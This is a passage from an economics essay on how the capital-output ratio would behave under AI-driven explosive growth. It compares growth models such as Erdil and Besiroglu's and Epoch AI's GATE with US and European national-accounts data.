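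The same equation gives a better guess at the ratio in an economy growing 30% a year. With Korinek and Suh's values for ρ and η, and 5% depreciation, q would have to be 0.69 and households would invest 51% of output. The ratio would be about 1.4, which is twice the 0.7 it would be if investment stayed at 24%, but still less than half of 3.

### When machines also do the research

Automating research can make capital more productive, so that growth no longer settles at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek first consider an economy where machines do the research but production still needs people. Research effort then grows with the capital stock, which can keep growing even if the population doesn't. To work out when this leads to an explosion, they assume that the ratio of capital to output stays constant. This is reasonable for moderate growth, but it can't hold all the way through an explosion.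 With a ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, investment would absorb all output once growth reached 28%.

In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh prove that output becomes infinite in finite time once machines do enough of the tasks in both production and research. A growing capital stock speeds up research, and better technology then produces more output to invest. They assume a constant saving rate, s, and no depreciation, so capital grows at the rate sY/K, and the capital-output ratio, K/Y, must reach zero on the date that growth becomes infinite.

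According to *Data-Driven Automation*, Jones and Tonetti also find a singularity in a model driven by the accumulation of ideas, if capital benefits enough from those ideas. The ratio would again go to zero at the singularity if the investment share stayed below 100%. But acceleration is very slow in their calibration, so with an unchanged investment share, the fall in the current-cost ratio would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

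*Data-Driven Automation* replaces ideas with data. Every task leaves records behind, which make machines better at it. Data doesn't wear out, so it keeps accumulating as long as production continues. In the simplified version, output equals AK and A rises with output itself:

A = Y^ω, with ω above zero

The capital-output ratio is 1/A, so it falls every time output grows. If ω is 0.5, each quadrupling of output halves the ratio.

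A hypothetical economy shows how quickly this could happen. It starts with a ratio of 3, invests 24% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year, and has an ω of 0.5. Output at first grows 6% a year. After about 14 years, output is six times as large and growing 30% a year, and the ratio has fallen to 1.2. Less than six years later, the equations give infinite output and a ratio of zero. The value of ω is only illustrative, and a smaller one would delay this outcome.

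This result still requires capital accumulation. If the capital stock is fixed, the same economy eventually stops growing because extra data helps less and less. If capital accumulates but there is no new data, growth stays finite. An explosion can therefore depend on rapid investment even while the ratio of capital to output falls towards zero.

### Hanson's supply of and demand for capital

Robin Hanson had reached a related conclusion by asking what would persuade people to finance such rapid growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he treated growth as the outcome of a market for investment. Technology determines which projects are possible, and investors fund the best ones first. Human impatience determines how much return people need before they will save. The main equations are

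required return = 3% + growth of consumption per person

growth of total consumption = savings share × total return on capital

His "capital" includes people's skills, and his savings share is the fraction of all capital that goes into making more capital, so neither matches the official statistics.

The market has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, a small rise in returns brings in much more saving, so better technology mostly raises the savings share and hardly changes returns. In the fast mode, saving is already close to its limit, so better technology can raise returns much more, and growth with them.

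Hanson's rough estimates put the world in the slow mode. Between 1750 and 1995 the savings share rose from 7% to 34%, while the total return rose only from 6% to 10%. These figures imply that capital in his broad sense fell from about 17 years of net output to 10. The estimates depend on his assumption, which he admits is arbitrary, that investors receive half of the benefits of their projects.

For consumption per person to grow 30% a year, investors would need a return of 33%. On the same assumption, the total return would have to be 66%, and broad capital would be worth only a year and a half of net output. The saving rate would also have to rise, to about 48%, but that is less than one and a half times its 1995 level, so most of the extra growth would have to come from more productive capital.

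Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this. Growth depends on the return on the worst project that still finds funding, so a few spectacular inventions are not enough. Investors also race to be first with an attractive project, which uses up most of the exceptional profit. As one input gets cheaper, the cost of the others soon limits the gain. He argued that even nearly free electricity generation would have only a small effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

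He thought the accumulated effect of all new technologies might bring the fast mode around 2150. Machines that can do every kind of work, which the later models assume, would come closer to meeting his condition than any technology of 1998, because they would raise returns on almost every project at once.

### What a falling ratio means for the return on capital

The yearly return on a dollar of capital, before depreciation, is capital's share of income divided by the capital-output ratio at current cost. With a share of 30% and a ratio of 3, the return is 10%, or 5% after depreciation of 5%. A lower ratio raises the return unless capital's share falls at least as fast.

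In Nordhaus's singularity case, the ratio falls while capital's share of income rises, so the return on capital climbs from 5% to about 140% in 70 years. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, where the ratio is 2 and nearly all income goes to capital, the return is 50% before depreciation and 40% after. Falling prices of capital goods would reduce the return further, because the equipment owners already have would lose value.

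In Nordhaus's singularity case, the return per dollar of capital keeps rising even as capital becomes abundant. The return on each unit of effective capital falls to less than 1% of its starting level, but a dollar buys 10% more of those units each year, which more than offsets the fall.

Returns fall to zero in his model if the elasticity of substitution is below one and the workforce is constant. Capital's share then shrinks towards zero, while the ordinary capital-output ratio settles at 0.24 ÷ 0.05, or 4.8. A return of zero before depreciation therefore implies stagnation. It can't occur in a singularity with one kind of good, because capital would receive nearly all of output, and output would grow without limit relative to the capital stock.

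The return on capital can also help to explain why the ratio is falling. Suppose the ratio drops from 3 to 2.67 because depreciation rises from 5% to 6%. If capital's share of income stays at 30%, the return before depreciation rises from 10% to 11.25%, but the return after depreciation is almost unchanged, moving from 5% to 5.25%. A fall caused by more productive capital would raise both returns. The two causes are harder to distinguish in practice because measured profits also include monopoly profits and income from assets missing from the accounts.

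### Why Stanford's tracker leaves the ratio out

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab excludes the capital-output ratio from its tracker because of "ambiguity about the direction of the effect". The lab argues that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Once capital accumulation drives growth, however, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, which would bring the ratio down.

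Computing power is a natural candidate for the first stage. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts its historical growth at 20 to 30% a year, far above that of output, and suggests that full automation could lift output growth towards the same rate. The ratio of computing capacity to output would rise rapidly until output growth caught up, then level off. But the order of the stages isn't certain. In the overnight version of Korinek and Suh's scenario, the capital-output ratio falls first and recovers later.

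The Lab tracks real interest rates instead, partly because more productive capital should push them up. That prediction has a clearer direction, although interest rates also respond to government borrowing, monetary policy and people's willingness to save.

The Lab's second stage is about capital that isn't fully adjusted for quality, whereas Nordhaus's prediction is about effective capital. The published real ratio lies somewhere between the two measures.

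## How much capital an automated economy would need

The models of full automation in the previous section assumed a value for q, the yearly output of a dollar of capital. The price of computing offers a rough way to estimate it. If a computer can do a person's job, investment can add workers just as it now adds machines, and the cost of the computer determines how many workers each dollar adds.

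Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, did this calculation for the United States:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

change in L = sfY/c − depreciation

change in K = s(1 − f)Y − depreciation

L is the number of workers, human and digital, and K is all other capital. The economy invests a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of that investment on digital workers, which cost c dollars each. A is general productivity, which stays constant, so the result doesn't depend on AI speeding up research.

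They chose A to match the US economy of 2019, which had output of about $20 trillion, 180 million workers and a capital stock of $70 trillion in 2017 prices. Its capital-output ratio was therefore 3.5. Long-run growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to digital workers. Ignoring depreciation, it settles at

growth = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Growth reaches 30% a year if the cost of a digital worker, c, is no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. One estimate puts c at about $15,000, based on the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, a normal share for a rich country, to grow 30% a year.

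The same equations give an estimate of q. At $15,000 per digital worker, each dollar of capital, including digital workers, would produce about $1.51 a year, so the current-cost ratio would settle at 0.66, less than a fifth of its 2019 level.

### What a digital worker costs

The $15,000 figure is probably too low. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's own assumptions, a $30,000 chip running at 40% of capacity does the work of 1.6 people, which comes to about $19,000 per worker before electricity, buildings and networking. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, the same chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. That is equivalent to one worker, so the cost per worker is $30,000.

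Some jobs may need far more computing than others. *GATE* assumes that the hardest tasks need a billion times as much as the easiest. At the paper's starting price for hardware, the hardest tasks would need about $1 million of it per worker. If the requirement rises by a constant factor from each task to the next, and workers are spread evenly over the tasks, the average is about $48,000 per worker.

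The table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's growth equation to this range of costs. The fourth column adds the depreciation rates from *GATE*, which are 30% a year for computing hardware and 6.5% for other capital.

| Cost of a digital worker | Basis | Investment share for 30% growth, no depreciation | With depreciation | Capital-output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Computing ten times cheaper | 4% | 7% | 0.13 |
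| $15,000 | Original estimate | 20% | 35% | 0.66 |
| $30,000 | Lower chip speed | 32% | 57% | 1.1 |
| $48,000 | Average over easy and hard tasks | 45% | 79% | 1.5 |
| $150,000 | Brain ten times as powerful | 100% | Impossible | 3.3 |
| $1 million | Every task as hard as the hardest | Impossible | Impossible | 12.6 |

Cheap digital workers mean fast growth and a low ratio, while expensive ones mean slow growth and a high ratio.

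At 2025 hardware prices, explosive growth would require an investment share of at least 57%, about twice the world's saving rate of 27%. Including robots would raise the required share further. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of the calculation, but estimate that a state-of-the-art industrial robot costs about $100,000. If half of all digital workers needed one, the average cost per worker would rise from $15,000 to $65,000, and even without depreciation the required investment share would rise from 20% to 56%.

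But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, $30,000 would fall to $3,000 in a little over eight years, and better software would reduce it faster. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for an explosion at today's prices, but much stronger evidence that, if AI can do the work, the cost of computing won't prevent one for long.

### From one workforce to sixty

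Building enough digital workers to match the US workforce would take relatively little capital. At $15,000 each, 180 million digital workers would cost $2.7 trillion, or 4% of the US capital stock. At $48,000 each, they would cost $8.7 trillion, or 12%.

The economy growing 30% a year needs far more digital workers. Its best mix is $2.33 of digital workers for every dollar of other capital. With the existing $70 trillion of other capital, that means $163 trillion, or 11 billion digital workers, about 60 for each present worker. The total capital stock would be more than three times as large as in 2019, but output would be almost 18 times as large.

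Eleven billion digital workers, serving the US economy alone, would need nearly 7 billion H100 chips at 1.6 workers per chip. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they could use almost 5 terawatts, about 30% of the world's present energy use, not counting cooling. More efficient chips would reduce the total.

At the start of the process, with a 20% investment share, one year's US investment is $4 trillion, enough for 267 million digital workers at $15,000 each. Once they were all working, output would be 89% higher and the capital stock only 6% larger, so the current-cost ratio of capital to output would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.0.

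But nobody could buy that many chips in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. A sudden order for more than twice that much hardware would drive up the price.

*GATE* has a formula for this. If a buyer adds hardware equal to a fraction i of the existing stock in one year, the cost as a multiple of the normal price is

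[(1 + 2i)^4 − 1] ÷ 8i

Expanding the existing stock by half raises the price per unit to 3.75 times normal, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times normal. If this formula held for hardware that does the work of 100 million people, $4 trillion would buy enough to do the work of about 59 million more, rather than 267 million. Output would still rise 22%. The formula's steepness is a guess, but on these numbers a chip shortage would greatly slow the acceleration without stopping it.

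### How GATE divides investment

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI can already replace any worker. *GATE* starts earlier, when AI can do about 10% of tasks, and people must decide how much to spend on getting the rest automated. Output in the model is

Y = A T^0.65 K^0.35

T combines all the tasks in the economy, whether people or AI systems do them, and K is capital other than computing. As in Korinek and Suh's model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner seeks the best path of consumption over time, discounting future benefits by 5% a year.

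The planner invests heavily in AI from the first year. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), puts the opening AI budget at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) puts it at 24%, or $25 trillion. The planner spends this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes reaching full automation even slightly sooner very valuable. Actual spending is far lower. AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

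Most of the AI budget comes at the expense of ordinary capital. The model starts with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of output. Replacing the 6.5% of capital that wears out each year costs $29 trillion, or about 27% of output, which is also the world's saving rate. If AI took 24% of output and total saving didn't change, only 3% would remain for all other investment, and the stock of buildings and conventional machines would shrink by nearly 6% in the first year. To keep that stock constant, the world would have to invest about half its output.

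The $450 trillion figure is doubtful because *GATE* derives it by dividing the saving rate by the depreciation rate, which leaves growth out of the steady-state formula. With 3% growth included, the same inputs give about $300 trillion. Ordinary capital would still shrink by more than 5%.

The total capital stock at current cost might therefore change little at first, as spending on computing replaced spending on buildings and other machines. Output would also change little at first, because the investment comes years before most of the automation. The capital-output ratio could therefore look stable even during a very large shift of investment into computing.

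Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and passes 30% when 50% to 70% are. Their model's standard settings produce 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They then add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12% when 40% of tasks are automated and becomes explosive only around full automation. The first two obstacles cut initial AI investment from 24% of output to 15%.

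Even 15% is many times what anyone has spent, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They think it may mean that the world is investing too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the model. The model's planner knows that full automation is achievable, and so has a far better investment opportunity than a company that doesn't know this. Automating physical work in the model also requires no robots, which understates the cost of automation.

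### Growth from better software

Software could raise output before much new capital appears. A better chip has to be manufactured and installed, while a better algorithm improves every chip already running. In *GATE*, effective computing (the hardware stock multiplied by the efficiency of its software) grows at the rate

software improvement − hardware depreciation + new hardware as a share of the stock

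At the model's starting values, software improves 70% a year and hardware depreciates 30% a year, so effective computing would grow 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip.

If AI already did all tasks, and the work it did grew in line with effective computing, that growth alone would raise output by 0.65 × 40%, or 26% a year, even if the world only replaced ordinary capital as it wore out. The current-cost ratio would fall at the same 26% a year, while the effective-capital ratio would fall much less.

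This pace would be hard to keep up. In the model, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next improvement harder, and research spending has to rise almost fivefold to compensate. At 70% a year, efficiency would double four times in four years, raising the required spending from $5 billion a year to about $3 trillion, even before the model's ceiling on software efficiency slowed progress.

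Some AI researchers expect software to improve much faster than this, as AI systems repeatedly improve themselves on existing hardware. Potlogea and Ho say the model in its usual form can't represent such an episode, because in it, software that improved by several factors of ten in a year would make the whole economy grow more than 1,000% a year. But AI could improve that quickly while companies took years to put it to use. Output and the capital stock would then show little of what was happening inside the laboratories.

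Software also can't lay bricks or move freight. Growth based on software could begin in office work and research with little new capital, but automating physical work would require robots, which would count as part of the capital stock.

### Construction time and scarce inputs

New capacity takes time to build. *GATE* cites a survey of 635 semiconductor plants in which the average time from the start of construction to production was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. Waiting for power stations and transmission lines can also delay a data centre.

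Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of such delays by letting investment respond only gradually to saving. If g is the growth rate without delays and d is the average delay in years, growth becomes

[√(1 + 4gd) − 1] ÷ 2d

They concluded that the effect was small enough to ignore, but it matters more near the threshold. An average delay of two years cuts 30% growth to 21%, and a delay of three years cuts it to 19%. Restoring 30% growth with a two-year delay would require an investment share of 32% instead of 20%. With either delay, the economy would still grow several times as fast as any rich country does today.

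Land and energy set more distant limits. By their figures, cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the planet receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. If land use rose in proportion to output, an economy growing 30% a year would fill all the habitable land in 16 years. Explosive growth could happen within those limits but couldn't last long without more efficient use of land.

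A tighter limit is how fast people can turn sunlight and empty land into power stations and factories. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI would help builders go twice as fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that China started from a much lower base and was catching up with richer countries. The objection is fair, since China could copy existing technologies and institutions, while an automated economy would have to develop new ways of building as it built.

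Epoch AI expects the supply of computing to keep growing for the next few years. Its report *AI in 2030* finds that current trends in investment, hardware and energy can continue until 2030, but lists shortages of chips or power and a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### Diminishing returns and the limits of demand

The think tank mainly objects that these models assume their conclusion. Once machines replace workers, they become AK models, which need exactly constant returns to capital. Growth eventually fades if returns are even slightly lower, and accelerates without limit if they are slightly higher.

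Growth does fade in the very long run, but it can fade slowly. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.95 instead of 1. An economy that starts out growing 30% a year would still grow 27% a year after its capital had increased tenfold, and 24% after it had increased a hundredfold. At a power of 0.9, the figures are 24% and 19%. Slightly diminishing returns would not prevent a decade or two of very fast growth.

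Large departures could, unless research made up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%. If research and capital both grow in line with output, growth feeds on itself when

0.32 + returns to capital > 1

Here the returns to capital are the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can increase, including digital workers, rise by 1%. Returns above 0.68 are enough.

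The Foundation for American Innovation replies that Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity halving every 13 years in the United States. The 0.32 estimate already accounts for that decline, so the finding alone doesn't refute the condition. The think tank's stronger objection is that the estimate comes from an economy with human researchers and modest growth. It expects the return to fall towards zero when the number of AI researchers rises enormously, unless there is a major breakthrough. No one has data from such an economy. If the think tank is right, the accelerating version of the argument fails, but the digital-worker calculation is unaffected because it assumes no research progress.

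Another objection in the critique is that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. An economy that invested 35% of its output would avoid this extreme, because it would consume the other 65% and consumption would grow as fast as output. Erdil and Besiroglu add that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would require output to grow many times over. Demand therefore has room to grow, but the income might not reach the people who want to spend it. Very rich owners might save most of their income, which would help finance new capital but reduce demand for what that capital produced.

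Erdil and Besiroglu rate explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that sustained 30% growth is possible, but expects a speed-up that "could be quite dramatic" and then fades. The capital-output ratio at current cost would probably fall during such a speed-up and rise again afterwards, according to the steady-state formula.

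## What US national accounts show

Nordhaus's capital-output test uses the real ratio. Nordhaus took the stock of private fixed assets from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, with prices adjusted for quality, and divided it by gross business product, the output of the business sector. His revised draft gives these average yearly changes relative to output:

| Period | All private fixed assets | All equipment | Information-processing equipment | Computers | Software | Research and development |
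|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −0.5% | +0.7% | +6.4% | No figure | +18.2% | +2.5% |
| 1990–2000 | −1.2% | +0.4% | +5.5% | +21.1% | +10.2% | +0.4% |
| 2000–2012 | −0.2% | +0.6% | +3.9% | +6.3% | +3.2% | +1.4% |

The ratio of private capital to business output fell by about a quarter over the 52 years, or just under 0.6% a year. A ratio of 3 would have fallen to 2.2.

Information capital grew faster than output throughout, but by a shrinking margin. The ratio of software to output doubled about every four years before 1990, but at its growth rate after 2000 it would take 22 years to double. If a singularity were approaching, the doubling time should get shorter. Software was also only 1.6% of private fixed assets in 2012, too little for its growth to lift the total.

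The table above leaves out two sets of growth rates that can't both be right. Nordhaus lists intellectual property products twice, once as a total and once as "nonresidential". The two lines should match, since software and research aren't housing, and his next table gives them identical shares of the capital stock in every year. But relative to output, the total grows 4.3%, 4.4% and 4.1% a year, while the nonresidential line grows 2.0%, 2.1% and 1.8%. The gap is exactly 2.3 points in each period, which looks like a formula error.

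The lower figures are almost certainly correct. In 2000–2012, software rose 3.2% a year relative to output and research 1.4%. The only other component, artistic originals such as films, books and music, made up about a fifth of the category. For the whole category to rise 4.1%, the stock of originals would have had to grow about 13% a year faster than output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts their growth at between 2% and 4% a year in that period, before subtracting output growth. The error matters little for the test, because even if it had carried over into the total, it would have changed the last period's figure by only about 0.15 points a year.

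A bigger problem is that Nordhaus's capital stock includes homes, which are now about half of all private fixed assets, while business output excludes the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. His ratio can therefore fall because the country is building fewer homes, even if companies have as much capital per dollar of output as before.

### The ratio at today's prices

The current-cost ratio tells a different story over the same years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives the value of private fixed assets at the end of each year since 1925. Dividing by that year's GDP produces the last column here:

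| Year | Private fixed assets, $ trillion | GDP, $ trillion | Current-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 1933 | 0.20 | 0.057 | 3.4 |
| 1944 | 0.33 | 0.224 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| 1980 | 7.12 | 2.86 | 2.49 |
| 2000 | 21.4 | 10.3 | 2.09 |
| 2012 | 36.6 | 16.3 | 2.25 |
| 2019 | 49.6 | 21.5 | 2.30 |
| 2022 | 66.3 | 26.1 | 2.55 |
| 2024 | 70.3 | 29.3 | 2.40 |

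Between 1960 and 2012, Nordhaus's real capital-output ratio fell by a quarter, while the current-cost ratio rose by about 10%. The two use slightly different measures of output, but most of the gap arose because capital goods as a whole became more expensive relative to output. Computers became much cheaper, but they are a small part of the capital stock. Buildings and other structures make up 80% of all US fixed assets in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026).

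The level of the ratio depends heavily on which assets it includes. The next table shows three versions of the capital stock, each divided by GDP. The figures for all fixed assets, including roads, schools and other government property, come from *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025) by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The last column uses a separate BEA series and leaves out government assets and housing.

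| Year | All fixed assets | Private fixed assets | Private assets without housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.19 | 2.43 | 1.26 |
| 2021 | 3.26 | 2.50 | 1.27 |
| 2022 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 3.19 | 2.45 | 1.25 |
| 2024 | 3.12 | 2.40 | 1.23 |

All three ratios rose until 2022 and then fell by 5% or 6% in two years. The broadest one has since fallen a little further, from 3.07 in the last quarter of 2024 to 3.04 in the third quarter of 2025. The later ratio is the Federal Reserve's $94.6 trillion valuation of all fixed assets divided by GDP of about $31.1 trillion a year, and the earlier one is calculated the same way.

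### Stocks and capital services

Both versions of the ratio so far measure capital by its value as an asset. The work that capital does in a year, which economists call capital services, is a more natural measure for a theory of production. A $1,000 computer that lasts four years must do more work each year than $1,000 worth of warehouse, because its owner has much less time to recover the price.

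The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the growth of capital services by weighting each type of asset by its rental price, roughly what a firm would pay to rent it for a year. This price covers the owner's return, depreciation and any change in the asset's market value, with an adjustment for taxes.

Suppose owners need a 5% return, buildings lose 2% of their value each year and computers lose 30%. Using $100 of buildings for a year then costs $7, and using $100 of computers costs $35. If an economy has $95 of buildings growing 1% a year and $5 of computers growing 20%, its capital stock grows just under 2% a year. Its capital services grow about 5%, because they weight each asset's growth by its share of the total annual cost of use. With output growing 3%, the stock falls by about 1% a year relative to output while services rise by about 2%.

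Something similar happened in the United States. These are the average yearly growth rates for private business, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Period | Capital services | Output | Output per unit of capital services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 3.4% | 2.8% | −0.6% |
| 2007–2019 | 2.4% | 2.1% | −0.2% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.6% | 2.7% | +0.1% |

In the yearly index that accompanies these figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* (2026), output per unit of capital services fell from 113.2 in 1990 to 98.6 in 2012. Capital services therefore rose 15% relative to output, while Nordhaus's ratio of capital stocks to output fell about 13%.

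Weighting explains part of the difference, and coverage explains some of the rest. The services measure leaves out owner-occupied homes and government assets, but includes rented housing, land and inventories.

The steady-state formula applies to capital stocks, because it describes how investment and depreciation change a stock. Nordhaus's prediction is about effective capital as an input to production, which is closer to capital services. If services are the better measure for his prediction, his finding of a falling ratio is fragile, because the services measure was rising through most of the period he studied.

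His broader conclusion also holds with this measure. In the version of his simulation tabulated earlier, the effective-capital ratio rises about 9% a year at first. The measured services-output ratio rose only about 0.5% a year in the 1990s, even though the services of business computers were growing almost 29% a year. The ratio rose at about the same rate in 2000–2007, rose more slowly in 2007–2019, and has hardly changed since.

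Measures of capital services, unlike measures of the capital stock, weight each asset by its rental price. Most firms own their buildings and machines, so statisticians have to estimate these prices by assuming that every asset in an industry earns the same rate of return. If software earns more than office buildings, the estimates give software too little weight. The figure for the latest year is also less certain, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it from 6 broad types of asset instead of the usual 90.

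### How the choice of years changes the answer

Capital changes slowly because each year's investment is small compared with the existing stock, but output can drop within months. If output falls 3% in a recession while capital grows 1%, the capital-output ratio rises about 4%, enough to cancel eight years of decline at 0.5% a year. This is why Kaldor allowed for idle capacity when he described the ratio as steady.

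In the most extreme case, the Great Depression, the current-cost ratio of private assets to GDP rose from 2.4 in 1929 to 3.4 in 1933. The value of the assets fell by more than a fifth, but GDP fell by almost half. By 1944, wartime production had raised GDP to nearly four times its 1933 level with little new private capital, and the ratio had fallen to 1.5. In 2024 it was 2.4, the same as in 1929.

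Even in periods without a depression, choosing different start and end dates can produce almost any trend. The current-cost ratio rose by a third between 1966 and 1980, then fell 16% by 2000 and rose 22% by 2022. Capital services also rose by about a third relative to business output between 1966, a boom year, and 1982, a year of deep recession.

The yearly index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows how much the starting point matters for recent trends:

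| Starting year | Change in the services-output ratio by 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1987 | +13.6% |
| 2000 | +6.5% |
| 2007 | +2.1% |
| 2009 | −5.7% |
| 2012 | −2.4% |
| 2019 | −0.5% |
| 2020 | −5.7% |

The ratio of capital to output has risen since 2007 but fallen since 2009, when a recession had pushed output to a low point. The ratio jumped 5.5% in 2020 as the pandemic closed businesses, and almost all of that increase disappeared the following year. Comparing years at similar stages of the business cycle, such as 2007 and 2019, removes most of these temporary swings.

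Nordhaus's periods have the same problem. The 1990s period, with a decline of 1.2% a year, ended at the top of a long boom, which lowered the ratio of capital to output. The next period began at that peak and ended in 2012, when the economy was still recovering from the financial crisis, so its decline of 0.2% a year probably understates the trend. From 1990 to 2012 as a whole, the ratio fell by about 0.65% a year, close to the 0.5% of the previous three decades. The data give little reason to think that the decline sped up in the 1990s and then almost stopped.

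### What has happened since 2012

| Measure | Since 2012 | Most recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratio of private capital stock to business output | Still falling | About −0.9% a year in 2019–2024 |
| Capital services relative to business output | Down 2.4% by 2025 | Flat since 2015 |
| Current-cost ratio of private assets to GDP | Up 7% by 2024 | Down 6% since 2022 |

Extending Nordhaus's test requires the real ratio of capital to output. Its recent path can be inferred from net investment, which is investment minus depreciation. Dividing a year's net investment by the capital stock at the start of the year gives the approximate growth rate of the real capital stock. Net investment in this table comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net private domestic investment* (2024).

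| Year | Net private fixed investment, $ billion | Private stock at start of year, $ billion | Growth of the real stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 787 | 49,625 | 1.6% |
| 2021 | 1,002 | 51,901 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 1,092 | 59,240 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 1,132 | 66,312 | 1.7% |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real net fixed investment (chain-type quantity index)* (2025) shows that real net investment rose 2.3% in 2024, so the capital stock again grew about 1.7%. Over the five years, the real stock grew about 9% and private business output about 14%, so the real capital-output ratio fell by almost 5%. That is a decline of 0.9% a year, faster than Nordhaus's average for 1960–2012. If output is measured by GDP instead, the decline is about 0.65% a year.

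These estimates probably understate the fall slightly. Each year's investment is measured in that year's prices, while the opening stock is measured in the prices of the previous December, so the rapid inflation of 2021 and 2022 makes the stock appear to grow a little faster than it did.

Evidence for the years just before this is less complete but also suggests a falling ratio. CEIC's *Net Stock of Fixed Assets and Consumer Durable Goods*, a commercial database's copy of the official quantity indexes, shows that the real stock of all US fixed assets grew 7.7% between 2009 and 2016. Real GDP grew about 17%, so the real capital-to-GDP ratio fell about 8%. Part of that fall was due to the recovery from the recession, but the ratio was still falling in 2016, when the stock grew 1.3% and GDP grew 1.8%. Net investment in 2019 implies that the private stock grew 2.0% that year, again more slowly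 than GDP.

Housing accounts for much of the fall after 2009. Builders recovered slowly from the housing crash, so the real housing stock grew only 4.2% in those seven years, while all other fixed assets grew 9.6%. Relative to GDP, housing fell 11% and the other assets fell 6%.

The ratio of capital services to output, which had been rising since at least 1987, has levelled off, so it conflicts less sharply with the stock figures than it did before 2012. It levelled off mainly because growth in capital services slowed from 4.5% a year in the 1990s to 2.6% in 2019–2025. Output growth slowed too, but by less. Capital deepening continued, with services per hour worked growing 2.2% a year after 2019.

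The rise in the current-cost ratio came from prices. Private fixed assets gained 14% in value in 2021 and another 12% in 2022, although the real stock grew less than 2% in each year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates real holding gains, which are changes in the value of existing assets beyond general inflation. Owners of private fixed assets had real holding gains of $6.6 trillion in 2020–2022 and losses of $1.7 trillion over the next two years. Subtracting the net gain from the 2024 stock would reduce the ratio from 2.40 to about 2.23, below its 2019 level. This rough calculation suggests that capital was more expensive in 2024 than in 2019 and that Americans had less of it relative to output.

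Information capital has kept growing faster than output. In private business, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth in software services rose from 7.3% a year in 2007–2019 to 10.6% in 2019–2024, while growth in information-processing equipment slowed from 6.9% to 5.7%. Equipment as a whole grew 1.7% a year in 2019–2024, a percentage point less than output. It had outgrown output in all three of Nordhaus's periods. These figures by type of asset end in 2024, so they cover only the early part of the AI build-out.

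## What data from other countries and wealth records show

Nordhaus tested only the United States, where the real ratio of the capital stock to output has been falling for decades. Other countries don't share a common trend. The real ratio has fallen in Germany and Switzerland, risen fast in China, and moved so little in some other European countries that a data revision can reverse its direction.

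People often confuse the capital-output ratio with capital per hour worked or with national wealth. Capital per hour worked has grown more slowly in most large rich economies since about 2008, but that doesn't necessarily mean the capital-output ratio has fallen. National wealth has risen steeply relative to income, partly because land and company shares have become more expensive.

### Capital stocks relative to GDP

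The European Commission's AMECO database publishes the real ratio directly. These figures come from DBnomics' *Net capital stock per unit of gross domestic product at constant prices*, a November 2024 copy of the AMECO series:

| Country | 2000 | 2007 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| Switzerland | 3.36 | 3.16 | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Austria | 3.12 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 3.25 |
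| Belgium | 2.63 | 2.53 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Canada | 1.41 | 1.64 | 2.10 | No figure |

Germany's capital-output ratio fell from 3.05 in 2003 to 2.73 in 2019, or about 0.7% a year, despite jumping briefly in the 2009 recession. That is slightly faster than the US ratio fell in Nordhaus's data. In Austria and Belgium, which have similar economies and trade heavily with Germany, the ratio rose after 2007.

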